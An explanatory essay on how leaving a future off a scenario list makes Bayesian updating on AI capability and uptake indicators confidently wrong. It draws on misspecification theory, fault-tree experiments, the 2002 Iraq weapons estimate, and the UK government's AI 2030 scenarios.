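# How incomplete scenario sets make AI signposts misleading

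## How a missing future misleads the indicators

Scenario planning is a way of preparing for a future that nobody can forecast with much confidence. A planner writes down several different futures, called the scenario set, and asks how a policy or an investment would fare in each. Governments, companies and research groups do this for artificial intelligence, often looking ahead to around 2030.

Many planners then choose signposts, or indicators, which are observable quantities they expect to differ between the listed futures. If AI spreads quickly through the economy in one future and barely spreads in another, the share of firms paying for AI tools is a natural signpost. Planners watch that share and revise their view of which future is coming.

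This practice can mislead a planner even when the indicators are good. Suppose she leaves a real possibility off her list, and this omitted future is the one that happens. The readings will still fit some listed futures better than others, so if she compares only those, she can become very confident in a future that isn't happening. More precise measurement doesn't fix this, and more measurement can make it worse. The reason is fairly simple arithmetic, as a small invented example shows.

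### Two futures and two indicators

A planner might consider two futures for AI. In future A, capability (what AI systems could do if tested or used well) rises, and uptake (how widely and deeply firms and people use them) follows. In future B, progress slows. The planner hasn't thought of future C, in which capability keeps rising but uptake lags.

She tracks an uptake indicator, which reads "high" or "low" each time she checks it, and a capability indicator, which reads "rising" or "flat". For each future, she needs the likelihood of each reading, which is the probability of seeing that reading if that future is the true one.

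| Reading | A: capability rises, uptake follows | B: progress slows | C: capability rises, uptake lags (omitted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptake reads low | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Capability reads rising | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Indicators are noisy, so none of these numbers is 0 or 1. Even in future A, one uptake reading in five is low. C matches B on uptake and A on capability.

A likelihood answers the question "if B were true, how often would uptake read low?" The planner wants the reverse: now that uptake has read low, how probable is B? Bayes' rule gets her from one to the other. She starts with a prior probability for each future (what she believed before looking), multiplies it by the likelihood of what she saw, and divides by the total of those products across the list:

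P(B | data) = P(B) × P(data | B) ÷ [P(A) × P(data | A) + P(B) × P(data | B)]

The result is the posterior probability. The introductory paper *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) describes the denominator as the overall probability of the data, taken across every option in the model. For the planner, those options are only the futures on her list.

Suppose she now has three uptake readings, all low, and one capability reading, which is rising. If the readings are independent of one another within any given future, she can multiply their likelihoods:

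- under A, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.0072
- under B, 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.0512

With priors of 50% each, the products are 0.0036 for A and 0.0256 for B, which add up to 0.0292. Dividing 0.0256 by 0.0292 gives B a posterior of about 88% and leaves A with about 12%.

People make large decisions on less than 88% confidence, so the planner might reasonably start moving money away from anything that assumed rapid progress. Yet one of her four readings was "capability rising", which had only a one-in-ten chance under future B, and the three uptake readings outweighed it. The four readings together were also improbable under both A and B. Dividing by 0.0292 hides this, because it rescales the two products to total 100% no matter how small they were.

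### Ruling out rivals

The planner has used a soft version of eliminative inference, the detective's method of ruling out suspects until one is left. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, a philosophy paper about when scientists may trust this method, describes it in Bayesian terms. When evidence lowers the probability of one theory, the freed probability goes to the remaining theories. Some also goes to the catch-all hypothesis, the claim that none of the listed theories is true, if its initial probability was above zero. (Whether anyone can sensibly assign it such a probability is disputed.) Our planner gave the catch-all no probability, so when A fell from 50% to 12%, all 38 percentage points went to B.

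If the list is complete, this is what should happen, because either A or B must be true and evidence against A therefore supports B. If the list is incomplete, the premise "either A or B" is false, and evidence against A supports B only along with every other future that would explain it. Future C predicts low uptake as strongly as B does, so the evidence behind those 38 points supports C equally well. Once the capability reading is added, the evidence favors C over B.

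*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* describes two ways that a seemingly complete list of theories can fall short. People may not notice that the theories leave a gap. A subtler mistake is to cover every possibility by including an entry so general that nobody can work out what it predicts. The paper's example pairs the hypothesis that the Earth's rotation fully explains the sun's apparent motion with the denial of that hypothesis. One of the two must be true. But some ways for the hypothesis to be false would produce stellar parallax (a small apparent shift in the positions of stars) and others wouldn't, so the denial has no definite observable consequences. Something similar happened in research on human origins. The options that humans evolved only in Africa, only elsewhere, in both, or not at all cover every possibility. But they stopped being useful as genetic data accumulated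 and researchers began comparing many theories about how much each archaic population had contributed.

The planner could make the same mistake while trying to fix her list. Suppose she relabels B as "anything other than A", so that the list covers every possibility. She then needs the probability of a rising capability reading under that label. It is 0.1 if progress has slowed and 0.9 if uptake is merely lagging, and she can't combine the two without first thinking of C, the scenario she originally missed. If she does think of it and weights the two cases equally, the combined likelihood is 0.5, and her four readings give "anything other than A" a probability of about 97%. That is correct but almost useless, because the label covers both a world in which AI stalls and one in which it advances quickly but is little used.

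### Putting the missing future back

Now suppose the planner lists C as a separate scenario with a prior of 0.2, and gives A and B priors of 0.4 each. The planner still thinks C is the least likely of the three, and the four readings are the same as before.

| Future | Prior | Likelihood of the four readings | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.0072 | 0.00288 | 2.5% |
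| B | 0.4 | 0.0512 | 0.02048 | 17.7% |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.4608 | 0.09216 | 79.8% |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.11552 | 100% |

C rises from 20% to about 80%, and B ends up at about 18%. On the shorter list, the same evidence from the same world put B at 88%.

The odds between A and B haven't moved at all. On the two-future list B was ahead by 0.0256 to 0.0036, a ratio of 7.1. On the three-future list it is ahead by 0.02048 to 0.00288, which is again 7.1. This has to be so. The total in the denominator is the only place where C affects the posteriors of A and B, and when the planner divides one posterior by the other, the denominator cancels. (The priors matter too: she has to take C's 20% from A and B in equal proportion, as here.)

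The planner was right that B accounts for her readings seven times better than A does. Her mistake was to conclude from this that B is probably true, and rechecking her multiplication would not reveal it.

The result doesn't depend on a generous prior for C either. If C starts at 1%, with A and B at 49.5% each, the same four readings raise C to about 14%, and a second identical batch raises it to about 62%. Leaving C off the list amounts to giving it a prior of zero, so its probability stays at zero whatever the readings are.

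### More data and the nearest wrong future

If a scenario set includes the true future, collecting more evidence over time usually identifies it, as long as the indicators would read differently in each future. A set that lacks the true future is what statisticians call misspecified, meaning that none of its options matches the process that generates the data. Jewson (2026) explains in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that, in ordinary models of fixed size, the influence of the prior shrinks as data accumulate, but more data generally does not reduce the effect of a wrong model.

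Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions belief ends up inside a set of options that depends on the model, on what the prior allows, and on the true distribution of the observations. If the set contains more than one option, belief may never settle on one. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a much more general version, in which belief concentrates near the options closest to the truth, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Scenario sets need only the simplest case, a finite list, which Sosa and colleagues describe. If observations are independent and come from one fixed process, every option has a positive prior, and one option is uniquely nearest to the truth at a finite distance, then the probability of that option tends to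 1 and the probability of every other option tends to 0, whether or not the truth is on the list.

Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two sets of probabilities for the same observations. If C is the true future and B a listed one, the divergence of B from C is

D(C‖B) = sum over all possible readings x of P(x | C) × ln[P(x | C) ÷ P(x | B)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. Put in words: take the readings that the true future would generate, see how much more probable each one is under the truth than under B, and average the logarithm of that ratio. The divergence is zero if B and C give every reading the same probability, and positive otherwise.

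In the example, B and C agree about uptake, so an uptake reading puts no distance between them. A and C disagree about it:

0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 0.83

For a capability reading it is the other way round. A and C agree, at distance zero, and B is far off:

0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 1.76

Two futures are close in this sense if they make similar predictions about the chosen indicators. They may still differ greatly in what the planner cares about. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) makes this point about scientific models in general: belief concentrates on the available models that best approximate the distribution of the data, and these may or may not give accurate values for the quantities of scientific interest.

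### The mix of indicators picks the winner

Which listed future is nearer to C depends on how many readings of each kind the planner collects. We call one batch of readings a round and suppose that C is true.

| Readings per round | Distance from C to A | Distance from C to B | Nearer listed future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 uptake, 1 capability | 2.50 | 1.76 | B, by 0.74 |
| 2 uptake, 1 capability | 1.66 | 1.76 | A, by 0.09 |
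| 1 uptake, 1 capability | 0.83 | 1.76 | A, by 0.93 |

The gap in the last column is also the average change per round in the log odds between A and B. With three uptake readings to one capability reading, the log odds shift towards B by about 0.74 a round, which roughly doubles the odds on B each round. After ten rounds at that average, even odds would become about 1,600 to 1 in favour of B. With one reading of each kind, the log odds shift towards A by about 0.93 a round.

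Two planners in the same world, with the same two futures on their lists and equally good data, could therefore grow steadily more certain of opposite conclusions, both wrong, because they happened to collect different statistics. A planner with three uptake surveys for every capability test would conclude that progress has slowed, while one with equal numbers of each would conclude that uptake is following capability.

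This problem is easy to miss because the mix of indicators does almost no harm when the list of scenarios is complete. If A were true, each uptake reading would move the log odds towards A by 0.83 on average, and each capability reading by 1.76. Any mix would lead to the right answer, and only the speed would vary. A planner who believes that A and B are the only possibilities therefore has no reason to worry about the balance, because she expects both indicators to point to whichever one is true.

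The result also depends on the assumption that the readings are independent. Three uptake surveys may all be picking up the same fact about the same firms. If the planner decides that her three low readings are really one reading taken three times, the likelihoods become 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 under A and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 under B. With C missing from the list, that decision alone changes the result from 88% for B to about 69% for A.

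An incomplete scenario set also affects which indicators planners choose. In *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025) study learning methods that use a model first to decide which data to collect and then to interpret them, and they note that a wrong model therefore harms both steps. Their mathematics concerns prediction from regression models, so it carries over to scenarios only as an analogy, though a close one. A planner who picks signposts because they separate A from B will reject any indicator that reads the same in both, even though some of those indicators might have read very differently in the missing scenario, C.

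### Confidence arrives before reliability

The discussion so far concerns averages and long runs, but real planners have only a few years of patchy data. Short runs mislead in a different way. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) examines why Bayesian methods so often report near-certainty about evolutionary trees, even when different analyses of the same data give conflicting trees. One puzzle it discusses resembles the planner's problem. Researchers simulate data from a "star tree", in which three species split from a common ancestor at the same moment. They then ask the method to choose among the three trees in which one pair split later, leaving the star tree off the list. The data favour none of the three, and most biologists would like the method to give each a probability of one third. Instead, the probabilities vary from one simulated dataset to the next, sometimes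 with strong support for a single tree.

In Yang and Zhu's simplest example, a fair coin is tossed, and the only two hypotheses are that it lands heads 40% of the time and that it lands heads 60% of the time. Both are equally wrong, but the posterior rarely stays near 50:50. With 1,000 tosses, about 73% of datasets give one hypothesis a posterior above 99%, and with a million tosses, more than 99% of datasets do. Chance variation in the number of heads is small as a share of the tosses, but it is usually enough to push the posterior for one of the wrong hypotheses close to 100%.

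Even when one hypothesis is closer to the truth, the method can need many tosses to favor it reliably. When the choice is between 42% and 60%, the 42% hypothesis is less wrong and must win eventually, but at 1,000 tosses the 60% hypothesis still gets more than 99% probability in about 15% of datasets. In the paper's words, the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". According to the paper, this happens only when one hypothesis is too low and the other is too high. When the choice is between 40% and 42%, the better one wins without trouble.

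A and B are an opposed pair in much the same way, since C agrees with each exactly where it contradicts the other. If C is true and the planner starts at 50:50 between A and B, then collects ten rounds of three uptake readings and one capability reading, she ends up more than 99% sure of B about 68% of the time. About 6% of the time she ends up more than 99% sure of A, the listed future that is further from the truth. With two uptake readings per capability reading, A and B are almost equally far from C, and the average drift in her belief is so weak that it would take well over 400 rounds to match the ordinary scatter around it. At one round per quarter, that is more than a century, during which she would often be very sure of A or B.

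The problem also occurs with real data, though toy examples might exaggerate it. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (Oelrich, Ding and colleagues, 2020) revisits a well-known comparison of nine versions of a macroeconomic model of a type central banks use for policy analysis. The original comparison gave one version a probability of 0.99. Oelrich and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,000 resampled versions of the data, and a large fraction of the resamples gave a different version a probability above 0.90. In 35% of the resamples, one version received a probability above 0.99, but which version it was varied among five of the nine. A brain-imaging study showed the same pattern. It had reported a probability of 1.00 that a sound signal entered through one region, yet a non-negligible share of resamples conclusively favored another.

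Their explanation should worry scenario planners in particular, because a scenario set is usually a small number of futures deliberately chosen to be far apart. For regression models, they prove that the verdict becomes more erratic as the compared models approximate the truth in more widely different ways. They also warn that using a small set of models to mark out the range of possibilities is highly likely to produce overconfidence. The theorem isn't about scenarios and doesn't directly apply to planners who never calculate a posterior, but there is no obvious reason why informal judgment would do better on the same kind of list.

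One standard precaution is to discount the evidence. Jewson describes methods that raise each likelihood to a power below 1, which makes the posterior less extreme. If the planner uses a power of one half, her odds in favour of B shrink from 7.1 to about 2.7, and her probability for B falls from 88% to 73%. This usefully reduces her overconfidence, but B is still ahead of A, her odds still drift in the same direction over many rounds, and C is still missing from her scenarios.

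### When a scenario set becomes a list of hypotheses

Scenario planners reasonably reply that a scenario set is meant to stretch thinking, not to list hypotheses. A board that has always assumed rapid growth, for example, considers a world where growth stops and discovers that its plan would fail there. For that purpose, the futures don't have to be exhaustive, nobody has to believe that any of them will happen exactly as described, and there is little reason to assign them probabilities. A set containing only A and B could serve that purpose very well if it led the planner to a policy that works in both.

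The reply is correct as far as it goes. Nothing in the arithmetic above counts against a scenario set that people use in this way, because nobody is updating on anything. (C might still contain a surprise that neither A nor B prepares them for, but that is an ordinary limit on imagination and every method has it.)

An incomplete scenario set becomes misleading when someone uses it to interpret the present. Asking "Which of these futures are we in?" presupposes that the answer is on the list, and signposts tend to reinforce that assumption because the planner chose them to tell the listed futures apart. An official who remarks that business use of AI has been flat for three quarters, so this must be the slowdown scenario, has informally reasoned by elimination from a list that nobody built for that purpose. This can affect her decisions fairly quickly. In future B, she could safely put off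 work on the misuse of very capable systems because such systems aren't coming soon. In future C, they are coming, most firms are ignoring them, and the few people who use them well may include the ones she ought to worry about.

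## Why people overlook what a list leaves out

A planner who noticed a gap in her scenario set could fix it in a few minutes. But psychologists have fairly good evidence that people tend not to notice such gaps, and that warning them the list is incomplete helps surprisingly little. Nobody yet knows which AI future will arrive by 2030, so this evidence comes from cases where the missing item is known: a set of experiments about cars that won't start, and the 2002 judgement that Iraq held banned weapons.

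### The car that won't start

Engineers use a diagram called a fault tree to organise the things that could go wrong with a system. In *Fault Trees*, the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) drew one for the event "a car fails to start" and varied how they presented it. They later set out the main figures in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

College students imagined 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start, and estimated how many delays came from each cause on a diagram. One group saw the full diagram, which had six named branches and a seventh called "all other problems". Two other groups saw pruned versions, each with three of the named branches missing. The instructions told every group that the named branches probably didn't cover all the possibilities, and that this was why the last branch was there.

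If a student sees no branch for the ignition system, the student should add the share for ignition failures to "all other problems". The table shows what happened when the researchers removed the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief (such as vandalism). The last column is calculated from their data by taking the answers of the students who saw the full diagram, deleting those three branches, and scaling up the rest to total 100%.

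| Branch | Full diagram (93 students) | Pruned diagram (29 students) | Full-diagram answers, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | 43.2% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | 31.6% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | 12.4% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 12.8% |
| Starting system | 19.5% | not shown | |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | not shown | |
| Mischief | 5.1% | not shown | |

"All other problems" should have risen to 46.8%, but it reached only 14%. The last two columns are close because, on average, the students answered almost as if the three missing causes didn't exist and their share had been divided proportionally among the remaining causes. Bayes' rule redistributes probability in the same way when a planner has left out a future. In both cases, the comparisons between listed items are preserved (students rated the battery about 1.4 times as common a cause as the fuel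 system on both diagrams), but the absolute numbers are badly wrong.

The match is looser in the other two comparisons. When the researchers removed the battery, fuel and engine branches instead, "all other problems" should have risen to 61.1% but reached only 22.7%. They also tested the first pruning on professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. The mechanics should have assigned the branch 44.1% but assigned it 21.5%.

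Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, which seems slightly harsh. On the same pruned diagram, about 41% of the missing share went to the mechanics' "all other problems" branch, against about 16% for the students. Still, even professional mechanics misplaced more than half of it. Only 13 mechanics saw the full diagram and 16 the pruned one, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

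A second experiment replicated the student result and also found that people who saw a pruned diagram judged starting failures from all causes combined to be less likely. For a planner, this would mean that omitting a danger makes the total danger look smaller and the listed dangers look like a larger share of it.

Engineers have made similar omissions with real systems. Slovic and colleagues mention the DC-10 airliner, whose designers hadn't realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because nobody had separated their electrical cables. A list of ways each system could fail independently would leave out that shared cause. These examples were picked after the event, so we can't use them to estimate how often experts miss a branch, but they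 do show that experts, and not only students filling in a form, make this mistake.

### Why the missing causes fade

The most natural explanation is availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Slovic and colleagues favoured this explanation, and wrote that what was "out of sight" was "effectively out of mind". A student who sees the word "ignition" remembers ignition trouble, but one who sees only "all other problems" has to search her memory for it and probably stops early.

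There are at least three rivals:

- **Ambiguity.** The categories may have fuzzy edges. A corroded cable between the battery and the starter motor could count as a battery problem or as a starting-system problem. When the starting-system branch is missing, a sensible student might file the cable under "battery". She hasn't forgotten anything, and some of the apparent error is only reclassification.
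- **Credibility.** People may assume that whoever drew the diagram knew which causes mattered. A cause that didn't earn its own branch is then presumably a minor one.
- **Even division.** People may begin by splitting the probability equally among whatever branches they see, and then adjust too little for what they know about cars.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tried to separate the effects of availability, ambiguity and credibility. They varied how believable the story behind the diagram was. In a separate task, they observed which causes people could think of themselves, to isolate the role of memory.

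The even-division account came later, from Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*. They call the equal starting split an "ignorance prior", and the resulting bias "partition dependence", because the answer depends on how the possibilities are divided. In five studies they found it for both separate events and continuous quantities. Forgetting and ambiguity can explain little of the bias for continuous quantities, because an analyst who divides a range of temperatures into four bands instead of seven hides nothing, and the edges of the bands are clear. Fox and Clemen conclude that the earlier explanations can't fully account for partition dependence. They also found that the bias shrinks as people know more about the subject, and that leading experts in decision analysis still show it.

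An even split can't fully explain the car experiment either. Dividing probability evenly over the four branches of the pruned diagram puts 25% on "all other problems". A student who started there and adjusted partway towards 46.8% would end up above 25%, but the students averaged 14%. Even if the students with the full diagram were also drawn towards equal shares, which would inflate the 46.8%, at least the simplest version of this account fails, because no weighted average of an even split and a single fixed belief gives both 14% and 46.8%. Something else must have lowered the estimates for the missing causes, and forgetting seems the most likely explanation.

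The distinction matters to planners because each mechanism would mislead them under different conditions. Forgetting does the most harm when the omitted future is unfamiliar, and credibility does the most when the scenario set comes from a respected body. When people divide probability evenly among the listed scenarios, the number of scenarios of each kind shifts their beliefs. A planner with three scenarios about rapid progress and one about stagnation will tend to give rapid progress too much probability, while a planner with the reverse mix will tend to give stagnation too much.

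Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, tested the last of these by repeating four studies with 603 American participants recruited online. The original studies, published by Fox and Rottenstreich in 2003, asked about the same event in two different wordings. Asking how likely it is that next Sunday will be hotter than every other day of the week suggests two possibilities, that it will or it won't, and so a starting point of one half. Asking how likely it is that the hottest day of the week will be Sunday suggests seven possibilities, and so a starting point of one seventh. In one of the 2003 studies, people read part of a recommendation letter and judged a job candidate's chance of success. The median answer was 40% under the two-way wording and 23% under the wording that suggested a whole field of candidates.

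Ding and Feldman describe their replication as mostly successful, though with weaker effects than the original. They found support in the recommendation-letter study and in most of the questions where people knew almost nothing, but no consistent support in the one study that asked people to choose between options, some for real rewards, instead of stating a probability. In the original 2003 study, 23% took the riskier option under one wording and 11% under the other. The wording of a list therefore seems to affect people's stated beliefs more reliably than their choices. The replication's participants were members of the public, not forecasters. The best evidence about professionals still comes from Fox and Clemen's work with decision analysts and the study of 29 mechanics.

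### Spelling a possibility out

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a more general theory, which covers the car experiment as a special case. In *Support Theory* (1994) they propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, meaning roughly how strong the evidence for it feels, and a person who compares description A with description B judges

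P(A rather than B) = s(A) ÷ [s(A) + s(B)]

where s is the support. The important assumption is about what happens when someone "unpacks" a description into its parts. "All other problems" and "starting system, ignition system, mischief and all other problems" can refer to exactly the same set of breakdowns, but the longer description usually gathers more support. Unpacking a possibility therefore raises its judged probability, and unpacking its rivals lowers it. The car experiment gives a sense of how large this can be: the same set of causes received 14% as a single phrase and 46.8% when the diagram named its parts.

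This is a problem for anyone who hopes to fix a scenario set by adding "something else" at the end. The students already had that line, and an instruction explaining why they needed it. People will give far more support to a two-page scenario in which AI spreads through every office than to "something else", even if "something else" covers more of what could happen.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein compared groups of people with each other, so their experiment shows that the groups were inconsistent, but not which group was closer to how cars really fail. If naming a cause inflates its estimated probability, then perhaps the students with the full diagram gave mischief too high a probability. A planner who adds a missing future to her list should likewise expect it to gain some probability merely from being there, and part of that gain may be undeserved.

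Support theory also has exceptions. It implies that when people judge two possibilities that together cover everything, the two probabilities should add up to 100%. Idson, Krantz and colleagues found in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that the total is sometimes above 100% and sometimes below. Their proposed extension still assumes that people turn perceived evidence into numbers, but no longer assumes that the two probabilities always add up to 100%.

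### The Iraqi weapons

American intelligence analysts could have learned about this research well before 2002. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles that Heuer wrote for internal use at the CIA between 1978 and 1986, for which he selected the psychological experiments that seemed most relevant to analysts. These included the experiment with the mechanics, according to a review of the book on the blog Datadoodle.

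In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies stated in a joint assessment, called a National Intelligence Estimate, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Most of the agencies also believed it had restarted its nuclear programme. The United Nations had banned all of these after the 1991 Gulf War. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, and the team that then searched the country found some old chemical munitions but no stockpiles. Charles Duelfer, who led the team when it reported in 2004, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and had given up its biological programme by the mid-1990s.

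The analysts had relied on three kinds of evidence, and a presidential commission went through them in 2005. (People usually call its work the Silberman–Robb report, after the two chairmen.)

The first was Iraq's attempt to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA judged that they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes suited ordinary artillery rockets much better, and they were right.

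Iraq had hidden weapons from inspectors before, so analysts treated missing evidence as a sign that it was hiding them well. They also saw tanker trucks more often at suspected chemical sites and inferred that activity there was increasing. The commission pointed out that American satellites had started photographing those sites more often, which could by itself have produced the extra sightings.

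Finally, Iraq had spent much of the 1990s impeding UN inspectors, who left in 1998. It was hard to see why a government would endure years of crippling sanctions to protect weapons it didn't have.

All this points strongly to active weapons programmes if the only alternative is that Iraq had disarmed and was willing to prove it. The analysts gave little weight to a third possibility, that Iraq had largely disarmed but kept behaving as though it hadn't. In Duelfer's account, Saddam Hussein wanted to end sanctions while leaving Iran, which Iraq had fought from 1980 to 1988, unsure of how weak he was. He also hoped to rebuild some of the programmes later. A government with these aims would buy dual-use goods, keep secrets and obstruct inspectors, much as a government with weapons would.

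Listing secretive disarmament as a hypothesis might not have changed the conclusion, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an analyst in 2002 gives active programmes a prior of 75%, open disarmament 20%, and secretive disarmament only 5%, because it seems so strange. The evidence has a probability of 0.5 under active programmes, 0.5 under secretive disarmament and 0.05 under open disarmament. If she leaves out secretive disarmament, she ends up about 97% sure of active programmes. If she includes it, she is still about 91% sure, and still wrong. Active programmes and secretive disarmament predict the evidence equally well, so the evidence can't separate them, and secretive disarmament stays about as improbable as it was at the start.

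This is close to the view of the political scientist Robert Jervis. In *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006), he criticised the agencies for failing to test alternative hypotheses and for ignoring negative evidence. But he didn't think better methods would have led them to the truth. He argued that their inferences were reasonable, and more plausible at the time than the alternatives. Even the intelligence services of countries that opposed the war believed Iraq had some kind of programme. Jervis thought better work would have produced a less certain estimate, and that official investigators who implied more were relying on hindsight. The Silberman–Robb commission was harsher about the agencies' work, and complained that analysts had in effect demanded proof that Iraq *didn't* have the weapons. But it accepted that Iraq's decision to disarm and hide the fact was very hard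 to guess.

Jervis seems right about October 2002, but his argument is weaker for the months that followed. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in late November and had found no stockpiles by March. Suppose the probability of months of empty searches was 0.3 if Iraq had active programmes and 0.9 if it didn't. The analyst with two hypotheses would lower the probability of active programmes only from 97% to 93%. The analyst with three would lower it from 91% to 78%, and would now give secretive disarmament about 16%. Both would still think active programmes likely, but 78% is a weaker basis for war than 93%, and another round of empty searches would widen the gap.

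The result depends heavily on the figure of 0.3. An analyst who believes that Iraq can hide anything will think a search is just as likely to come up empty with weapons as without, so empty searches can't change her mind. She can keep that belief even after listing a rival hypothesis that predicts empty searches, but listing it makes it harder to avoid asking what an inspector should expect to see if the programmes were active.

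Secretive disarmament may also have been less far-fetched than it now looks in the official histories. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, defected in 1995 and told UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. By 2002, Scott Ritter, a former inspector, was arguing publicly that the country was largely disarmed. If the analyst had taken them seriously enough to give secretive disarmament a starting probability of 20% instead of 5%, with the extra 15 points taken from active programmes, she would have ended at about 48% for active programmes after the same evidence and empty searches.

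Historians still disagree about what the missing hypothesis should have said. In *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources to dispute that Saddam was deliberately bluffing to deter Iran. She argues that the regime tried to show it had disarmed, but feared the consequences of admitting how much it had cheated in the past and struggled to get its own officials to cooperate with inspectors. An analyst who listed "disarmed, but bluffing Iran" in 2002 might have been wrong about Saddam's motive, but the entry would still have been useful because it predicted what the inspectors would find.

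## The UK government's five AI scenarios for 2030

Historians could compare the Iraq estimate with what the search teams found, but it is too early to compare AI scenarios for 2030 with what happens. Readers can still check a published scenario set for missing futures. The UK government's set is unusually easy to check because every scenario is scored on the same numerical scales.

The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on science, first set out the scenarios in *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024). It wrote the report quickly in 2023 to inform that November's AI Safety Summit. The report is dated January 2024 but was published in April 2025. The Office released a revised set in June 2026, in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). Departments use the scenarios mainly to test whether a policy would still work in very different futures.

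### How 32 futures became five

For the 2023 set, the Office consulted more than 70 experts from industry, academia and government. It grouped 27 factors that might shape the future of AI into five critical uncertainties, meaning factors that are both important and hard to predict. These were how capable AI becomes, who owns it and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people and businesses use it, and how well countries cooperate.

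For each factor, the Office wrote down two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. At the low end of capability, AI improves gradually and still works under human oversight. At the high end, an early form of artificial general intelligence acts without human input and sets its own goals. Five factors with two outcomes each give 32 possible futures, too many to write up.

To shorten the list, the Office used a form of morphological analysis, a method for working out how several factors could plausibly combine. It goes roughly like this:

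1. List the factors and the possible outcomes of each.
2. Pair every outcome with every outcome of every other factor. Five factors make ten pairs of factors, and each of those has four combinations of outcomes, so there are 40 pairs to judge.
3. For each pair, ask whether both outcomes could hold in the same world.
4. Delete every full combination that contains a rejected pair.

The advantage is that people only have to think about two outcomes at a time, but rejecting a single pair removes a quarter of the 32 possible futures. A pair settles two of the five factors and leaves the other three free, so it appears in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 futures. The Office ended up with 13 combinations, which could have taken as few as four rejections. This happens if someone takes one outcome from each factor, lines the five up, and judges each incompatible with the next. The Office's account of its method doesn't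 name the pairs it rejected, so the real number may have been higher.

Step 3 can remove a future that could still happen. The Office was looking for combinations that were particularly implausible or incoherent, and the method deletes both. An incoherent combination contradicts itself and can't happen, but an implausible one is only hard to believe, as secretive disarmament was in 2002. Deleting an implausible future treats it as if its prior were zero.

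The vote was the other stage at which a future could be lost. Experts voted on the 13 scenarios that had passed the coherence test, and the Office kept five that it considered diverse and interesting enough. It dropped the other eight, although nobody had claimed that they couldn't happen. A vote like this can exclude a future that is quite likely but dull.

The Office also chose not to include a largely benign scenario, because it wanted hard cases for testing policy and because most of its experts thought a good outcome would require government action, which the scenarios deliberately leave out. That choice makes sense for a stress test, but if AI turns out fairly well, anyone using the 2023 set to interpret events will have only troubled futures to choose from.

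The Office kept some stranger possibilities as "wildcards", which it considered possible but unlikely by 2030. One was a movement of people who opt out of AI-based services. Planners could test a plan against wildcards as sudden shocks, but wildcards had no scores of their own, so no combination of readings could point to one.

### The 2026 scores

The revision kept the broad factors and split one of them in two, making six. The Office says it used the same methodology as before, though the narrowing from 32 to 13 to five that it describes is the one from 2023. (Six factors with two outcomes each would give 64 combinations.)

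It scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on every factor, and the low scores represent more capability and adoption than a reader might expect. A capability score of 1 still means AI is substantially better than today's and can automate many digital tasks, though it is unreliable on long, open-ended ones. In the scenarios that score 3, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and can do most of what a remote worker does. At 5, it outperforms experts at nearly everything. An adoption score of 1 means people and firms use AI regularly, but mainly for certain tasks and in certain sectors, with tight limits on what it may do on its own. At 5, AI is used throughout business and daily life and has a great deal of freedom to act.

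| 2026 scenario | Capability | Adoption | The Office's assumption about businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | A small proportion have integrated AI, at about the pace of electrification in the early 20th century |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | A sizeable minority, at about the pace of the internet in the early 21st century |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | Around half, at the pace of smartphones in the 2010s |
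| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | The majority, at an unprecedented pace |
| Take-Off | 5 | 4 | Most, at an unprecedented pace |

On a five-by-five grid of capability and adoption scores, no scenario falls in the nine squares where capability is 3 or more and adoption is 3 or less. The opposite corner, where fairly weak AI is heavily used everywhere, is also empty.

Five scenarios can't fill all 25 squares, but they are enough to cover the four corners of the grid for one pair of factors. Covering the corners for every pair at once is harder, but many departments will care about this pair.

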